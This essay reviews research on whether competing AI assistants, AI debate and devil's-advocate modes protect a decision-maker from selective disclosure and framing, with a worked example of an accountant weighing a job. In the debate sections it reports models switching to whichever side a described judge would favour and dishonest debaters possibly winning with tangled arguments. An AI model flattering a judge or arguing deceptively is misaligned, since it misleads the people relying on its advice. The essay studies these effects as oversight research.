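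The argument works only if the switch leads to the same decisions whichever company makes it. Collina and colleagues' simplest theorem guarantees this by assuming that a perfectly aligned assistant could teach the decider exactly which action is best, given all the information she and the assistants have. She would then choose the same action whichever company provided that assistant.

Another theorem drops the requirement that the user learn the best action exactly. Instead, she honestly reports her estimates in every round and chooses her final action partly at random, favoring better ones. Her facts and the assistants' facts must also overlap, roughly in the sense that learning one set makes the other less useful. She then gets close to the best possible result if the conversations are long enough. The theorem bounds her error in valuing an action by $10\zeta^{1/3}$, with $\zeta^2 = 3|\mathcal{A}|/(K\delta)$,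 where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $K$ the number of rounds and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. With two actions and a 1% chance of failure, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 600 trillion rounds. Real conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In the remaining theorem, the decider evaluates every assistant and consults only the one that would serve her best on average. If any company switched to the perfectly aligned rule, she would choose its assistant, so the result is the same whichever company switches. The $2\varepsilon$ guarantee then follows from the weighted-average condition alone. This may be the most realistic version, since an employer might well test several assistants and sign a contract with one.

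All three guarantees depend on companies responding to one another. Collina and colleagues show why with the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge's utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Each lawyer plans as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones, which is the most he can include with the judge still acquitting. The judge averages 5/3, while full information would give her 2. She would also average 5/3 if she ignored both lawyers and always convicted, so consulting them gains her nothing, even though their utilities add up exactly to hers. Someone who compares two AI assistants today may be in the same position if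 each developer trained its assistant without regard to the other.

### How close real models come to the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of models' judgements matches a target better than any single model does. The tests measured agreement between sets of ratings, and nobody in them received advice or made a decision.

One experiment used ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios. GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 cases as an everyday person would, and these ratings stood in for the user's. The same model then acted as 100 "advisors", each given a reworded prompt. The best weighted average of the advisors had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single advisor. But because one model supplied both the user's ratings and the advisors', this is weak evidence about people.

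MovieLens provides a human target, the average rating that viewers gave each film. The best weighted average of answers to 100 reworded prompts cut the error by about 71%, or 75% when the weights did not have to add up to 1. A simple average did worse than the best single advisor. The improvement came from fitting the weights to the viewers' ratings, which someone reading a panel of answers does not have.

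The test on OpinionQA, a dataset built from US opinion surveys, comes closest to the disagreements that matter for advice. Collina and colleagues compared nine language models with 50 respondents from each of four surveys. The best combination of models with non-negative weights consistently matched individual respondents more closely than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

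All three tests average the error over many questions, but the condition limits the error for every action in every state. A set of models could match someone's views on most questions and still all undervalue the option that matters in her case.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small simulated markets with up to six companies. The decider's utility never fell below the theoretical guarantee, and in most cases adding a second company raised it considerably.

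### What the model assumes about the decider

Most framing has no effect on the decider in this model, because she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and her utility function is fixed. "60% survive" and "40% close" lead her to the same choice, and an answer that opens with the pension cannot make her care more about security. The framing gap from wording or emphasis is therefore zero by assumption, with one advisor or with ten, so the theorems, which address selective information, cannot show that competition reduces it. In the version with partly random choices, her mistakes depend only on her estimates of each action's value, not on wording.

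Even there, the requirements are demanding. The accountant and the companies must start from the same probabilities. If she thinks start-ups nearly always fail and the assistants' developers assume otherwise, she will misjudge what an assistant's optimism implies. She must also know the conversation rules, because she can discount a biased answer only if she knows what the assistant would have told her had the facts been different. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn this from the product and its past answers. That seems plausible for a doctor who asks similar questions every day, but much less so for an accountant who changes jobs once a decade.

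The model also assumes that the user has unlimited attention and can question every assistant and combine the answers correctly. She would have less to read if she chose a single assistant, but she would then have to estimate how well each one would serve her across all her future questions. If she judges them by how convincing they sound, companies will compete to make their assistants more convincing. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is "highly stylized" and call for protocols that demand less of the participants.

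### Considerations that no advisor raises

The decider also knows every possible action and state before the conversation starts, but the accountant doesn't know them all if she has never heard that leaving early could cut the pension she has earned.

This kind of ignorance breaks the unraveling argument. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a seller has a quality rating, but the buyer doesn't know that ratings exist. Silence therefore doesn't change the buyer's beliefs, so a seller with a below-average rating keeps quiet. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) cites a similar result by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper and distinguishes awareness from information. Information rules out possibilities along a dimension someone already has in mind. Making her aware adds the dimension, and she cannot disregard it afterward.

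Competition can therefore correct some omissions easily, because only one advisor has to mention the missing fact. An assistant that wanted the accountant to stay at the hospital would tell her about the pension rule, and the software company's assistant could not make her forget it. But at least one advisor has to know the fact and gain from mentioning it, and in some cases nobody gains. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) identifies situations in which an informed party's only reasonable choice is to leave the other side unaware. AI companies might similarly share an interest in not suggesting that the accountant consult a human pension adviser. Assistants could also omit the same fact without any motive, because their training material has the same gaps.

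An accountant who knows about the pension rule may still find it hard to tell whether an assistant that didn't mention it withheld it or never found it. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unraveling fails when the decider is unsure how much evidence the advisor has and the advisor cannot prove that it has none. Hiding evidence is also easier when the decider has few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that full unraveling depends on the decider adjusting her action a little with every small change in belief. The accountant can only accept or decline, so an advisor that favours accepting needs to reveal just enough to persuade her to accept.

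### Competing interpretations of the same facts

Advisors can also compete over what known facts mean, which is closer to framing. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) considers people who cannot come up with new interpretations but adopt whichever proposed one makes the facts most likely.

In one example, an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who initially considers every success rate equally likely, and who correctly assumes that the rate never changed, should give the sixth start-up a 57% chance. A persuader tells the investor that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three results count. That raises the estimate to 80%. The persuader's account also fits the record better, giving it an 8.3% chance of occurring, compared with 1.7% under the true account. The investor therefore prefers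 the false account even when the true one is available.

A competitor can win by offering an explanation that fits the results better. Suppose a rival claims that all five results were bound to happen, whatever the entrepreneur's ability. This fits perfectly, so an investor who is willing to consider it adopts it. But it makes the record useless for judging the entrepreneur, so the estimate returns to 50%, where it stood before any results. The single persuader displaced the investor's estimate by 23 points, and competition reduces that to 7 points in the other direction. An experimenter who measured only displacement would call this a success, although the investor has learned nothing from five start-ups. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to work this way, and that even a persuader who wants people to believe the truth may do better with a false account that fits too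 well.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into two components in their *Online Appendix*. The information component is the value of learning the true interpretation, and the framing component is the further effect of adopting the persuader's interpretation instead. The investor in this example started with the true interpretation, so the whole effect was framing. Competition in the AI market would need to reduce the framing component to protect users from framing, but Collina and colleagues' model doesn't include that component.

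### Suppliers choose which positions get an advocate

Competition works better when advisors are penalized for distortion, but users may not impose that penalty themselves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far conversations with AI systems and skilled humans changed people's attitudes. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If an assistant's users can't notice its inaccuracies, the penalty has to come from fact-checkers, regulators or rivals.

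Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that giving everyone equal access to persuasive AI would not make the contest equal. The companies that build the models could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In Collina and colleagues' terms, such a decision can remove the advisor whose bias would have balanced the others. If every major supplier stopped its models from arguing against medication, the doctor could consult ten assistants and never hear the argument for physiotherapy. The same restriction would apply to a persona that favoured physiotherapy.

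## Two advisors arguing opposite sides

In a market of AI assistants, the accountant hears the case against the software job only if some company gains from making it. A debate ensures that she hears it by giving each answer an advocate. A single assigned critic would also raise objections, but wouldn't have to defend the other answer.

### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot check directly. Most experiments since then have followed roughly these steps:

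1. The experimenter shows two AI systems a question and assigns each of them one of two answers.
2. Each debater makes an opening argument for its answer.
3. In later rounds the debaters respond to each other, and in some versions the judge can question them.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, the judge picks an answer.
5. If the purpose is training, the winning debater gains exactly as much reward as the other loses.

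Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one advisor argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions the advisor. The assigned answer is wrong in about half of the sessions.

The design depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players can see a photo of a cat but the judge cannot, and one player must claim it shows a dog. If the honest player points out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest player can reply that grass would leave some green above or below that spot. Each new lie has to fit more facts, until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player can reveal to the judge. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in informal play, but they left formal tests with human judges to later work.

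*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. A dishonest debater might also win with an argument so tangled that the honest one cannot find the flaw.

In the original plan, developers would train systems by rewarding them for winning debates. The trained system could then answer questions directly, so users would not normally see a debate. The accountant, however, would be reading the debate as advice, so it has to help her in one sitting, regardless of what it might do for a model over many rounds of training.

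*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the mixed results of early experiments that measured whether judges got the right answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same setting. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

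### Debate against a single advisor

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. The debates ran for three rounds, and the copies used reference sources and could be questioned by the judges. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer picked at random. Each format had 448 sessions.

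Debate raised accuracy among mainstream judges from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Among sceptical judges, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. The sceptics' final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Because each person judged several claims, all of these results are less certain than they would be if every session had a different judge.

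Debate therefore helped both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage was larger among mainstream judges because the single advisor misled them more. Rahman and colleagues also report what happened when the single advisor was right and when it was wrong, and combining those figures shows how far it moved people.

| What the judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
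| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

Final accuracy differed by about 47 points depending on which side the consultant took (58 points among mainstream judges and 35 among sceptics). As in the fund experiment, the average hides this influence, and the design does not isolate the effect of framing. But debate is supposed to limit this kind of influence, and it prevents this particular gap by always giving both answers an advocate.

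Rahman and colleagues found that people switched to the consultant's answer in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them. This seems to contradict their suggestion that people often resisted a consultant who disagreed.

The advantage of debate also depends on the single advisor being wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable advisor, one that was right 70% of the time would match the accuracy of debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would raise people's accuracy to about 79%. Someone with a good assistant and a factual question might therefore do worse by reading a debate. This calculation doesn't apply to the accountant's choice, which has no right answer.

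Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as quantum computing or mirror-image molecules. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. Each person took part in only one session.

Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

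The groups started 10 points apart, and the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. A group that scores below 50% by guessing also tends to score closer to 50% if it guesses again. Guessing again can't explain most of the gain, however. It would have led about seven people to abandon a right answer for every ten who corrected a wrong one, but four people abandoned a right answer and 19 corrected a wrong one. Still, the debate group's final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% after consultancy.

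Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The 58.4% was not significantly different from guessing (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests). The researchers point out that it is very close to the main experiment's 57.6%, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −15 to +13 points, which is compatible with full transfer or with none.

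Combining several people's judgements gave better results. Carro and colleagues took individual answers from people who had read the same debate and later combined them into 72 groups of three, without having them vote together. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Averaging out individual errors could account for the extra accuracy. Individuals in the experiments that supplied the answers were right about 59% of the time after debate, and three independent judges with that accuracy would form a correct majority about 63% of the time.

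Discussing the debate in groups of two to four people did not make judgements more accurate. After the debate, 63.0% of judgements were right, compared with 62.2% after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An AI judge would save the accountant from reading the debate, but results with AI judges were inconsistent. Debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90% with GPT-5.2 as judge, while accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

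### Reading both cases before trusting an answer

An assistant can also show both sides without a full debate by writing a case for each answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an early GPT-3.5 model, whose own answer was right for three of each person's four questions, and they knew that it was right most of the time. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

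Reading both arguments made people shift less toward the model's own answer. The shift was measured in log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability a person gives to the model's answer. The log-odds rose by an average of 1.07 among people who had read both arguments and 1.60 among those who hadn't. Someone who started at 50% would end at 74% with both arguments and 83% without them.

Of the debate experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an opposing case reduces an advisor's influence, although it measured the influence of the advisor's answer, not of its framing. People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, but that result came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers found no significant evidence that the arguments reduced the influence of wrong answers more than that of right ones, so reading both arguments may have reduced over-reliance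 partly by making people rely less on the model even when it was right.

Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, at 73% with both arguments and 69% without them. The model alone scored 75%. People's probability estimates were also further from the truth, on average, when they had read both arguments. Recchia and colleagues gave people one argument per side with no rebuttals, so a longer exchange might have helped readers tell a strong argument from a weak one.

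### The last word and the better advocate

Giving each answer an advocate does not make the contest equal, because the order of speaking can favour one side. Suppose each debater can raise one point about the software job. The debater in favour can mention the raise or the new skills, and the debater against can mention the pension or the risk that the company will close. These invented figures show how likely the accountant is to accept after hearing each pair of points:

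| Point in favour | Answered by the pension | Answered by the risk of closure |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | 40% | 60% |
| New skills | 60% | 40% |

The lost pension cancels out the raise, and an early closure would leave her no time to learn the skills. Whoever speaks second can choose a reply to the other's argument, so the opponent can always bring her down to 40% by going second, and the debater in favour can always bring her up to 60%. The order alone makes a difference of 20 points, even though both debaters have the same facts to choose from.

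In general, if $\varphi(x,y)$ is the judge's final belief after one side argues $x$ and the other argues $y$, then

$$\max_x \min_y \varphi(x,y) \le \min_y \max_x \varphi(x,y).$$

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses this inequality to analyse a simplified debate in which every argument reveals one true fact. In this debate, a debater always does at least as well speaking second as speaking first.

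Irving and colleagues saw a small effect of turn order when AI debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an AI judge. The honest debater won 87.4% of the time when it went first and 90.4% when it went second.

The effect also appears in arguments about values. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the second debater could answer the first one's argument within the same round, the judge favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing of models. The experiment measured an AI judge's choices, so it doesn't show how much the order would affect a person.

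Designers can remove the advantage of replying by having both debaters write at the same time, but one argument still has to come first on the page. Experimenters show half of the judges the opposite order, which balances the average but does not help an individual reader, who sees only one order. Irving and colleagues suggest running two debates with the order reversed, which doubles the reading. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion throughout the debate. If the last statements still reverse that opinion, the debate has not settled the question.

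One side may also have a better advocate. Before the 2025 debates, Carro and colleagues asked each model about every dilemma several times, in different words, to find out which answer it favoured. All four models argued more persuasively for that answer. If the accountant's two debaters are copies of one model, the option it already favours will probably get the more persuasive case, so the model's prior can influence her even though both sides get equal space.

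She might not notice this from the quality of the arguments. A separate AI judge, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. A designer could use different models and have each argue both sides, but this would again mean more to read.

### When both debaters accept a misleading question

In all of the experiments with people, the researchers chose the question and its two answers, which itself framed the debate. Kovařík and Carey list both among the things that a debate's designer controls.

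Debate can restrict a judge to the two answers being argued, as an example in a 2026 paper by Carro and colleagues shows. The correct answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which significantly constrained the "existing market". The debater defending it dated the ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial service to 1976, three years later. The other answer was that the United States had only supported exploratory research and lost interest because supersonic flight wasn't viable. A judge who thought there had been a ban but no market yet could only pick the answer that seemed less wrong.

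The problem is more serious when someone has to act on the answer. Suppose a careers app runs a debate for the accountant on the question "Will she earn more over the next five years if she takes the job?" The hospital pays her 50,000 a year, or 250,000 over five years, and the software company would pay 60,000. If the company survives, she will earn 300,000. If it closes halfway through, and she spends six months out of work before returning to her old rate of pay, she will earn 250,000. With a 60% chance of survival, her expected earnings are

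$$0.6 \times 300{,}000 + 0.4 \times 250{,}000 = 280{,}000.$$

The debater arguing "no" can stress the risk of closure, but the one arguing "yes" can show that she comes out 30,000 ahead even after allowing for that risk, so a careful judge correctly picks "yes".

But leaving the hospital would also cost her 45,000 in pension rights, so she would be 15,000 worse off overall. The debater arguing "yes" has a reason not to mention this. The other debater has little to gain from raising it, because pension rights are not earnings and a judge who keeps to the question should disregard them. The accountant may therefore accept a job that leaves her with less money, even though neither debater lied and the better-supported answer won.

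This debate would pass an accuracy test. To detect the framing, an experimenter could give another group a debate on the question "Will she have less to live on in retirement if she takes the job?" The right answer is also "yes", since the extra earnings would not replace the lost pension even if she saved all of them. If more people accepted the job after the first debate than after the second, the difference would be a framing gap that debate had not removed.

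A broader question, such as whether she should take the job, would let both debaters mention the pension, but it has no established correct answer. The debaters can check the scores in the earlier weighted sum, but she sets the weights. If one debater says security should count for more, the other can't refute it the way the honest player refutes a claim about a photo. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it works for complex moral questions.

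Debate also tends to follow one line of argument. In Irving and colleagues' account of ideal play, the debaters pursue a single disputed point until the judge can settle it, rather than list everything relevant. If the debaters agree about the pension but dispute the company's chance of survival, the accountant may read three rounds about survival and hardly anything about the pension. Survival would then come to mind more easily than the pension, even if the pension matters more to her decision.

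Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of it. They expect this to work when the considerations simply add up, but are less sure about other cases. In Kovařík and Carey's simplified debate, either debater can reveal every fact the answer depends on if there are at least as many rounds as facts. They prove that such a debate leads to the truth, but this guarantee doesn't extend to shorter debates.

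### Letting debaters contest the question

The original protocol gives some protection against a poor list of options, because the debaters choose their own answers. In Irving and colleagues' example, if one debater proposes Alaska for a holiday and there is a better destination, the other can win by proposing it. In the accountant's case, a debater might suggest that she take the job but start four months later, if the penalty for leaving the pension scheme early would have ended by then. Researchers who assign two fixed answers can score accuracy easily but lose this protection.

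Debaters who choose their own sides may choose the same answer, which the original protocol allows, and the accountant would then hear no opposing case. They may also choose the answer they expect her to prefer. In the 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own view, then asked which side it would defend. The models often switched to the side such a judge would prefer, but did this much less often when they had no description of the judge. If an app tells its debaters that the accountant is cautious, both could argue that she should stay.

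A designer could keep the assigned answers but let either debater argue that the question is misleading. The debater arguing "no" in the earnings debate could then win by pointing out that the lost pension is worth more than the extra pay. Irving and colleagues propose a similar rule for questions too hard to answer, in which the judge rewards a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. They warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know.

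A right to contest the question could go wrong in the same way, since a debater who is losing on the facts would always want to attack the question. The rule could require the debater to name a specific consideration that the question leaves out and show that it could change the decision. The opponent could then dispute either point. Kovařík and Carey also mention a version in which the judge may ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate. This would let the accountant reject both answers and ask something else.

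None of these rules helps if the debaters lack the same knowledge, as two personas on one model may, or if the app instructs both to discuss only salary.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and seeing how the bias changes as the debate gets longer. Their experiment could be adapted to test these rules. To measure the effect of framing, researchers could give some people the earnings question and others the retirement question, and let the debaters contest the question for half of each group. A control group would decide without advice. After deciding, each person would need to see the full financial details and say whether she would still make the same choice, because a debater's objection to the question might replace one misleading frame with another.

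## Devil's-advocate modes

A devil's advocate needs only a proposal to attack, whereas a debate needs two advisors with different answers to defend. A developer can therefore add a devil's advocate to an ordinary assistant with a button and a line of instructions. Management researchers spent decades testing human devil's advocates, mostly by measuring whether groups made better decisions. Experiments with AI critics have instead measured reliance, accuracy or satisfaction.

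### Three ways to challenge a proposal

If an assistant has advised the accountant to take the software job, a devil's advocate first identifies what that advice assumes, such as that the company will survive long enough for her to benefit. It then argues against each assumption without suggesting alternatives. The accountant either revises the plan, which the devil's advocate can then attack again, or abandons it.

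In dialectical inquiry, a second advisor goes further by reversing the assumptions behind the first plan and building a rival plan on the reversed assumptions. If the first plan assumes that the accountant's income over the next five years matters most, the second advisor could assume that her income after 67 matters most and propose that she stay and ask for a promotion. After the two advisors argue, she decides which assumptions she accepts and builds a final plan on them. The management scholar Cosier calls the rival plan the fundamental difference from devil's advocacy, and suggests that managers might get the benefits of questioning their assumptions without a rival plan.

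Someone who "considers the opposite" writes down her provisional choice, lists reasons it could be wrong, and chooses again. An assistant can prompt her at each step, but she supplies the arguments herself.

These procedures differ in how they protect against a frame. Considering the opposite may remind the accountant of her pension, but it can't reveal a penalty for leaving early that she has never heard of. A devil's advocate could tell her about the penalty, but the procedure doesn't require it to look beyond the plan it is given. Dialectical inquiry has to start from different assumptions, so it seems more likely to raise a consideration the first answer left out.

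### Experiments with managers and students

Researchers have compared these procedures with the consensus approach, in which a group simply tries to agree, and the expert approach. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* explains that in the expert approach, decisions rest on analyses and proposals by staff experts. An AI assistant that gives one recommendation is more like the expert approach.

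Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more. The two methods did equally well. But members of these groups were less willing to accept their group's decision, which is a serious drawback if the same people have to carry it out. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time and members reacted more favorably, so one trial of a devil's-advocate mode may make it look worse than it would after a month of use.

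Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either conflict procedure produced significantly better recommendations than their average member did alone, whereas consensus groups did not. Structured disagreement apparently helped groups use what their members already knew, which would explain the better decisions. An accountant deciding alone has no colleagues whose knowledge an argument could draw out, so she may not get this benefit.

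Researchers disagreed for years about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry worked better. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the results statistically and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. Later, Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. This is surprising, since dialectical inquiry gives the group an alternative plan and devil's advocacy does not. Perhaps having a rival plan encourages people to choose between the two, while criticism alone forces them to look for their own.

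Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the five decades after dialectical inquiry first appeared in the field. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies suggested that dialectical inquiry works. The experiments mostly used students, and the field studies observed practising managers with real leaders present. A field study without a comparison group can't show what the managers would have decided otherwise, so the evidence for devil's advocacy is somewhat stronger. But that evidence concerns the quality of decisions, and a group can improve a plan while still framing the problem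 as the plan's author did.

### Critics who may not mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that assigning someone to disagree removes much of the value of disagreement. In *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. A first ballot showed each participant that two others also preferred a low award. In some groups another member, B, agreed with them. In others B argued for a high award, either as B's own opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted all the arguments, so B made the same case for a high award either way.

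Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that when participants listed their thoughts after hearing an assigned critic, the critic seemed mainly to have prompted thoughts that supported their original view. The researchers' follow-up tested three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants either knew that the advocate personally held the assigned position, knew that the advocate rejected it, or didn't know either way. Participants produced more and better solutions with a real dissenter than with any of the three.

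Nemeth's explanation in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* is that meeting someone who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, whereas you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference in what people chose to read. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and measured whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported their favoured option. Real disagreement among members prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did. This measure is closer to framing influence than decision quality is, because it concerns which considerations reach the group.

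These findings are compatible with Schweiger and colleagues' results, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a real opponent. The bolstering result is more worrying because it suggests that a devil's advocate could leave some people more attached to the choice it attacked.

An AI critic in a labelled mode has one weakness that follows from probability alone. The accountant knows that it would have attacked staying just as readily, so the fact that it objects is no evidence against the job. A dissenter who objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones is different. If she starts out thinking that the plan has a 50% chance of being bad, that dissenter's objection should raise her estimate to

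$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%,$$

before she has even considered the reasons. With a critic that attacks everything, only the reasons can change her mind.

This can't fully explain Nemeth and colleagues' results, since a devil's advocate did worse than an authentic dissenter even when participants knew that the advocate believed the argument. Something about being assigned the role seems to weaken the effect. The same problem could affect a button marked "devil's advocate", whatever the model would have answered without the instruction.

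However, an AI avoids some of the role's social difficulties. A person who plays devil's advocate risks losing the group's acceptance, and colleagues may feel awkward about pressing someone who is only pretending to disagree. The accountant can question an AI critic for as long as she likes. Researchers could test how much the role matters by showing people the same objection twice, once as the output of a devil's-advocate mode and once as the unprompted answer of a second model that actually recommended staying.

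### An AI critic in a group with a junior member

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues built a language-model devil's advocate for groups making decisions with AI help. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to groups in which one member has less power than the rest. They divided 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led seniors to favour stability and juniors to favour ambitious choices. Participants also believed the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, so the junior had a reason to keep quiet.

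In two 20-minute text chats, each group chose an employee to promote and a company to sign a contract with. In one of them, a system running on GPT-4o summarized the emerging opinion and posted a counterargument about every eight messages. It phrased its objections as questions and checked that it wasn't repeating itself. Participants then rated the experience on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, with AI | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, with AI |
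|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Mental workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors. The changes in psychological safety and workload were not significant, but with only 12 juniors the experiment could easily have missed a real change in either. The rise in satisfaction contrasts with Schweiger and colleagues' study, in which managers became less willing to accept decisions after structured conflict. People may resent criticism less when it doesn't come from a colleague.

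Every group already contained a real dissenter, the junior. One junior said the AI made it feel as though "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Lee and colleagues think the AI helped mainly by making disagreement easier, not through what it argued. If so, it would help less when someone decides alone. The ratings don't show whether the groups made better decisions, and the experiment did not measure how much participants relied on the AI or how much framing influenced them.

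Some participants doubted that the AI was worth the trouble. One junior said that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to decide without the AI and save energy. A senior found the objections useful at first but increasingly ignored them. Lee and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that groups could enter either of two cycles. A moderate amount of challenge would improve decisions and satisfaction, so people would keep using the AI. Too much would tire them, harm the discussion and make them stop using it.

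### Questions instead of objections

An assistant could avoid insincere criticism by asking the decider to find the objections herself. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), which analysed answers from 3,793 UK and US adults recruited in August 2025. One group had no AI, another could choose to use a chatbot, and a third had to message it before answering. A fourth group also had to message a chatbot, but one that BIT had instructed to withhold answers and ask reflective questions, such as "What if you looked at this from the opposite perspective?"

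BIT wrote two versions of each question and measured how much the version affected people's answers. This effect resembles a framing gap, but it came from the question, not the assistant. In one question, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. Without AI, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when they had paid the full price than when they had paid a small deposit. Among people who had to use the ordinary chatbot, the difference was 16 points.

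The ordinary chatbot also reduced outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, from 32 points to 10. It nearly removed the effect of a random number on people's estimates of daily births in the United States. But it made one bias worse. Adding a poor-value magazine subscription to a list lowered the share of people choosing the cheapest option by about 10 points without AI and about 30 points with it. In BIT's testing, the chatbot correctly identified that the extra option made the expensive bundle look good but still recommended the bundle, which may explain the larger effect.

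The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of these four biases. It may have helped a little with two of them, since the hotel effect was about 6 points smaller than without AI and outcome bias about 7 points smaller, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. The chatbot did make people's answers more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma, which suggests that reflection may help more with values than with facts.

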